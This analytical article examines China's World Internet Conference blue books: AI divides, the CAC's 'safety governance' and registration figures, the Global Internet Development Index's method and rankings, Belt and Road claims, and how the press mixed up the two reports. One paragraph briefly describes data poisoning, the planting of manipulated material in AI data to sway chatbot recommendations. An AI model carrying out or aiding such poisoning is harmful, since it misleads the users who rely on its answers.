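- Training data represent some populations badly, and the resulting systems fit local conditions poorly.
- Workers' skills are drifting apart, and with them their places in global production.
- International rules lag behind, and developing countries have little say in them.

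The World Bank sees a similar gap. In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) conclude that AI is reaching the world's poor slowly because of high costs and a lack of digital skills. AI has not affected most workplaces in poorer countries, and they fear that the divide could become permanent. The World Bank has no stake in Chinese diplomacy, so this is useful evidence that the gap exists, though not for any particular account of who is to blame.

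At the release, CCTV News also interviewed Chen Baihui (陈柏珲), a deputy head of the World Internet Conference's e-commerce committee, who recommended open-source AI. When developers publish their models for anyone to use, small businesses in developing countries can spend less on software. But this addresses only part of the divide that the Zhejiang researchers describe. The businesses still need computers to run the models and people who can adapt them, and the models may have been trained on data that include very little of the local language.

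### What "AI safety" covers

The CAC writes that the China report covers progress in AI 安全治理, which can be translated as "safety governance" or "security governance" because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The details from the 2026 release are mostly about how the state supervises AI products and the content they generate, but "safety governance" may make an English reader think of research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control.

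These details come from the China report and its launch. The world report also covers AI governance, but accounts of this material are much less specific. 李 mentions only that countries are writing rules and continuing to cooperate on AI governance, cross-border data and cybercrime.

Registration is the best-documented part of the Chinese system. CCTV News gives figures from the China report for June 2026, and 李 gives later figures from the launch.

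| Date | Generative AI services registered (备案) | Apps or features registered (登记) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 924 | 573 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |

The two columns refer to separate procedures. The second is for products that use an already registered model, such as a shopping app with another company's chatbot. The June and August totals are both cumulative, so they don't contradict each other. Companies registered 188 more services in about two months, a rise of 20%. The numbers show how many products have passed through the procedure, but don't measure how strict it is, how many products failed it or how well the registered ones behave.

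A representative of CACS also pointed to the revised Cybersecurity Law, which has a new Article 20 on the safety and development of AI. According to 李, the authorities have run enforcement campaigns against three practices: offering AI services without registering them, failing to label AI-generated content properly, and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulated material in the data that an AI system learns from or consults. A seller might do this to make chatbots recommend its products.

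Guangming Online's account of the China report moves directly from AI safety to data security and personal information, and later covers the protection of minors and the algorithms that platforms use to push content. It treats algorithms and "intelligent information services" as matters of users' rights and public order, a natural emphasis for a regulator whose main work is online content. Regulators elsewhere share some of these concerns. Other items, such as the strengthening of "mainstream" opinion online, which Guangming Online lists among the year's achievements, are matters of political control and have little to do with what "safety" means in English.

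The official summaries of 2019, 2025 and 2026, the chapter titles, and the press reports on the 2026 release discussed here do not mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI. The closest remark is from Cyrus Hodes (赛勒斯·霍德斯), the founder of an AI safety organization, who told CCTV News that countries learning to use AI should set up safety defenses at the same time. Hodes was commenting on Chinese policy, not on the contents of either book.

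CACS may discuss these risks even though the CAC's notice omits them. The notice has only one sentence on what the world report says about AI, and it also omits the $22.3 trillion forecast and the intelligence divide, both of which CCTV News attributes to the report. Any discussion of loss of control is most likely to be in the chapters on cybersecurity, law and international governance.

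## The country ranking and the press coverage

The Global Internet Development Index is the world report's composite score for countries. CACS introduced it in the first edition, and news reports have repeated it more than almost anything else in the series. The United States came first and China second in 2017, 2019, 2023 and 2024.

### How the index works

A composite index combines many measurements into one number, so its makers have to choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale and decide how much each one counts. CACS groups its indicators into six dimensions. The 2017 list below comes from *World internet report released, Guangdong tops nationwide*, an article on a Guangdong news site, and the 2024 list comes from Global Times.

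| 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Information infrastructure |
| Innovation capacity | Digital technology and innovation |
| Industry development | Digital economy |
| Internet application | – |
| – | Digital government |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Internet governance | International governance in cyberspace |

The 2024 dimensions match six of the book's eight regular subjects, all except media and law, so CACS may just have wanted the index to follow the chapters. The change could still affect the results. Counts of internet users and online shoppers fit under "internet application", where China would do well, but not under "digital government". The last dimension also sounds narrower, because "internet governance" could cover how a country runs its internet at home, while "international governance" suggests its part in diplomacy and standard-setting.

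Neither the official summaries nor the press reports give the index's indicators, weights or formula. The books have more detail, and the overview of the 2021 edition has separate parts on the index's construction, the indicator system and the results. The free overview from the World Internet Conference (2017) is probably the easiest place to look.

More is known about a second index, which CACS uses in the China report to compare 31 provinces, regions and cities. According to the official summary on a China Daily site, it had 6 primary, 17 secondary and 50 tertiary indicators in 2019. CACS weighted them using the "analytic hierarchy process", in which experts compare indicators two at a time and judge how much more important one is than the other. If there were only two indicators, and the experts judged security three times as important as infrastructure, security would get a weight of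 75% and infrastructure 25%. With more indicators, the judgments are rarely fully consistent, so the method uses the weights that match them most closely. CACS may weight the world index in the same way, but the summary mentions the method only for the Chinese one.

### The results

The table gives the results published in the press and in official summaries. The 2018 result comes from CCAS, an Indian think tank that studies China, and the 2023 list comes from CGTN's *BRI boosts internet development in less developed countries* (2023).

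| Edition | Countries | Leading countries, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | United States, China, South Korea, Japan, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| 2018 | 45 | China second; full order unclear |
| 2019 | 48 | United States, China, South Korea, United Kingdom, France |
| 2023 | 52 | United States, China, Singapore, Netherlands, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, Japan, Canada, France |
| 2024 | 52 | United States, China, South Korea, Finland, Singapore, Netherlands |

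The places below the top two are hard to compare over time because the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies (CACS) added countries and changed its method. The publisher's page for the 2018 volume advertises an improved index, and a year later CACS revised the evaluation system, the algorithm and the data collection. The United Kingdom was fourth in 2019 but outside the top ten in 2023. The British internet is unlikely to have fallen so far behind in four years, so the new method probably explains part of the drop.

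"Second in the world" also means second among the countries CACS selected, which were major economies and countries with a well-developed internet. The 38 countries of 2017 included 14 in Europe, 13 in Asia, six in the Americas, four in Africa and one in Oceania, according to Pandaily's *Report on World Internet Development Names US, China and South Korea*. This selection probably makes little difference at the top of the list, but averages for Africa or Latin America would be based on a few of the better-connected countries.

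Pandaily also gives the only score in these reports, 57.66 for the United States, which ranked first in 2017. If the scale runs to 100, that is far below the maximum. This would not be surprising in an index that combines totals with averages, because hardly any country leads in both.

In 2018, CACS reported that the United States led in innovation, industry development and security but came eighth in internet governance, behind countries such as the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. Those three countries are democracies with little censorship, so CACS can't have been rewarding state control alone, though a Chinese state institute might be expected to mark down China's main rival on this subject. China's own governance rank would be more revealing, but CACS does not give it.

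It is unclear whether CACS still ranks countries. In the 2019 summary, it called the assessment and ranking "an essential part" of the blue books. The official 2025 summary, also from China Daily, mentions no index. Neither does the CAC's notice on the 2026 edition, which refers instead to profiles of countries and regions in Asia, the Americas, Europe, Africa and Oceania. Second place had been good news for China, and Global Times put it in a headline in 2024, but the Chinese press reported no such result in the next two years. There was probably no new ranking, though CACS could have kept the index and stopped advertising it.

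### Why large countries do well

At the first release, Yang Shuzhen, then president of CACS, argued that existing international indices concentrate on special subjects and per-person measures. According to Pandaily, Yang thought these indices did not reflect the importance of totals, such as the number of internet users. CACS therefore combined totals with per-person measures.

An example shows how much this can matter. In 2024 China had nearly 1.1 billion internet users, 78% of its population. A hypothetical country of 5 million people with 95% of them online would have 4.75 million users, less than half a percent of China's number. Suppose the leader on each measure gets 100 points and the other country gets a proportional score.

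| | China | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100 | 0.4 |
| Share of people online | 82 | 100 |
| Average | 91 | 50 |

China wins by 41 points, though a larger share of the small country's people are online. The small country would win only if the number of users counted for less than about 15% of the score. CACS may well use a scale that shrinks large differences. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the small country would get about 74 points for its users instead of 0.4, and China's lead would fall to about four points.

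The published rankings suggest that a country's rank does not depend only on its size. Singapore, with about 6 million people, came third in 2023. India has more internet users than the United States but was not in the top ten. Counting totals probably helps China a good deal, since it trails many smaller countries in the share of people online, but that can't be the only reason for its position.

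Totals are reasonable to measure, because a large market supports large companies, which influence technical standards abroad. But an index that includes totals partly measures national power. "Development" usually refers to how well people live or how much they can do, and per-person figures are more useful for measuring that.

### Comparison with other indices

At the 2017 press conference, Yang also gave the index a political purpose, describing it as "the specification, standardization and indexing of President Xi Jinping's thought on global internet governance". A reader could take this as an admission that CACS designed the index to confirm a doctrine, but it may have been a routine tribute from a Chinese official. The results are some evidence for the milder reading, because China has not come first in any of the known rankings.

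Xu Yunhong, an assistant to Yang, made a more technical case, telling reporters that earlier indices had often neglected the total capacity of the internet industry and "measures on internet governance", and that China's experience showed both to be crucial. Xu's point about industry is fair, but the one about governance is weaker, at least today. The Network Readiness Index (2023), which assesses 134 economies with 58 variables, includes governance as one of its four pillars, along with technology, people and impact.

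The index was also not as new as CACS suggested. CNNIC's *国家信息化发展评价报告（2016）* (2016), which evaluated how far countries had adopted digital technology, came out a year earlier. It has sections on China's rise in the global ranking and its lead over the G20 average.

The ICT Development Index, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), takes nearly the opposite approach to the Chinese index. *The ICT Development Index 2026* (2026) covers 159 economies, three times as many, but uses only ten indicators, which measure whether people can get online in good conditions at a price they can afford. It scores each country from 0 to 100 against fixed targets, and a country's population gives it no advantage. The average score is 79, and 59 economies score between 90 and 100.

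ITU publishes these scores without a ranking, as its member states decided in 2022. ITU argues that connectivity is not a competition, since one country's progress does not hold back another's. It also points out that if every country scored at least 95, one would still rank last despite having almost reached the goal. This argument is good for an index of access but weaker for market share or influence over standards, where one country's gain can be another's loss. CACS also tries to measure some of that.

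ITU also reports that most of the data in its 2026 index are for 2024, and that it had to estimate or fill in 20% of the values. The index leaves out digital skills and online security because too few countries have comparable figures. Only eight countries have reported overall levels of digital skills since 2020. CACS covers security, innovation and government as well, so it must either have found data that ITU lacks or have relied on rougher measures, but a reader would need the list of indicators to know which.

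On governance, the CACS index differs most sharply from that of Freedom House, which scores internet freedom on obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights, and has put China at or near the bottom for years. CACS and Freedom House can both be applying their own criteria correctly, since a government that builds an elaborate system for controlling online content may gain points for "measures" in the CACS index and lose points in Freedom House's. A high rank in the CACS index is therefore not evidence that a country's internet is free.

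### Did the Belt and Road Initiative speed up internet growth?

The 2023 edition includes 21 developing countries. Internet use grew faster than the developed-country average in 15 of them, including Laos, Myanmar and Angola. Zhong wrote that this shows "to some extent" the stimulating effect of the Belt and Road Initiative. CGTN dropped the qualification and attributed the progress to the initiative, especially its digital part, the Digital Silk Road.

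A low starting point can easily produce this result. According to ITU's *Global offline population steadily declines to 2.6 billion people in 2023* (2023), the share of people online in low-income countries rose from 24% in 2022 to 27% in 2023, which is growth of 12.5%. In high-income countries, the share was already 93%, so bringing everyone else online would have meant growth of only 7.5%. Almost any poor country that is making progress will therefore score higher than rich ones on this measure, with or without Chinese help.

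Poorer countries also improved faster in percentage points, which allow a fairer comparison. They gained three points in one year, while high-income countries took three years to gain about the same. In 2024 ITU again found that low-income economies had improved fastest but remained far behind. The World Bank's *Connectivity* credits lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes Laos, Myanmar and Angola, with driving the worldwide rise in internet use from 64% in 2022 to 68% in 2024. India, the most populous country in that group, has not joined the Belt and Road Initiative, so much of this growth probably had little to do with the initiative.

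Zhong writes that "these developing countries" are all partners in the initiative. If this means all 21 countries in the Chinese sample, the six that did not grow faster were partners too, so partnership cannot explain why the other 15 did better.

This doesn't prove that the initiative had no effect. Chinese companies have built mobile networks and laid cables in many poor countries, and people need networks to get online. A proper test would compare partners and non-partners that had similar incomes and internet use at the start. It could also check whether growth sped up after Chinese projects were finished. The idea that China was driving the development of Belt and Road countries predates the data, since CNNIC's 2016 evaluation already had a section on it.

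### How the press has covered the series

Most Chinese coverage consists of official text or summaries of the press conference. In 2026, Xinhua's website and Legal Daily carried the CAC's notice. Guangming Online published a shorter version under a reporter's name, leaving out the passages on party meetings and a speech by Xi to the Politburo. China Radio International announced the books in Hindi and German. A longer Guangming Online article on the ten years of the series is almost entirely about the China report and contains no criticism.

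Commercial outlets in China have often based their coverage on other outlets' reports. In 2017, Yicai Global relied on the state-run China News Service, and Pandaily translated an article from Sina Technology. Articles that give the same ranking therefore don't independently confirm it, since nearly all of them go back to what CACS told reporters in Wuzhen.

Foreign coverage has been thin, and not always more critical. w.media's *China Seizes Second Spot in Global Internet Development* (2023), a technology trade press article, repeats the ranking without naming CACS or mentioning its link to the regulator. It also reports that the Belt and Road Initiative had a "notable positive influence" and that progress "accelerated" in 15 countries. CACS had found only that these countries grew faster than richer ones, which could be true even if their growth was slowing. CCAS did better in 2018 with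 a single paragraph that stated that CACS belongs to the CAC, gave the American result on governance, and noted Yang's remark that China's internet development was still "imbalanced".

Independent reviews are rare. Amit Rudra reviewed the first English volume in *Computing Reviews* in August 2019. In an excerpt on a bookseller's page, Rudra called it "a prodigious read", liked the comparisons between countries and recommended it to people who research internet technology. Booksellers nearly always quote favorable passages, so the full review may also include criticisms. Researchers outside China seem to have paid the series little attention. The most prominent references to it are official, such as one in the Chinese government's 2022 white paper.

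### Mixed-up volumes and missing attributions

Journalists often treat the two blue books as one. Yicai Global moved from the world ranking to the ranking of Chinese provinces as if both were in a single report. The Guangdong news site announced in its headline that the "world internet report" was out and that Guangdong was first in the country, but Guangdong's place comes from the China report. Global Times explained in 2024 that "the blue book" consists of two reports, but then used the singular for findings from either.

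A 2025 China Daily article makes it easy to credit findings to the wrong report. It opens by saying that China accounts for 40.3% of the world's patent applications for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, "according to a report" by CACS. The article names the China report only in the second paragraph, and the world report several paragraphs later. Because the figure is a share of a world total, a hurried reader would probably credit it to the world report rather than the China report. The same applies to the article's claim that China holds 60% of the world's AI patents.

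A Xinhua story on the same release, republished by China Daily (2025), distinguishes between the volumes and gives more detail about the world report. In that report, according to Xinhua, CACS described large improvements in the reasoning of language models and growing interest in AI-controlled machines. It also warned of risks from AI and called on countries to cooperate, while respecting each other's sovereignty, so that the technology develops safely and reliably. The official summary of the 2025 edition includes none of these points about risk.

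*Blaubücher der Welt-Internet-Konferenz 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), the German item from China Radio International, makes a different error by letting an interviewee's opinion read like a finding of the world report. It gives the report's $22.3 trillion forecast for AI and its warning about a new digital divide, then adds, without naming a source, that China wants a global mechanism for governing AI and "thereby" plays a leading role in the field. CCTV News had interviewed Cyrus Hodes and attributed to him the view that China is leading.

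The mistake is easy to miss because CACS has made similar claims itself. According to CGTN, it wrote in 2023 that China was "at the forefront of the world" in governing AI, but this was in the China report, not the world report.
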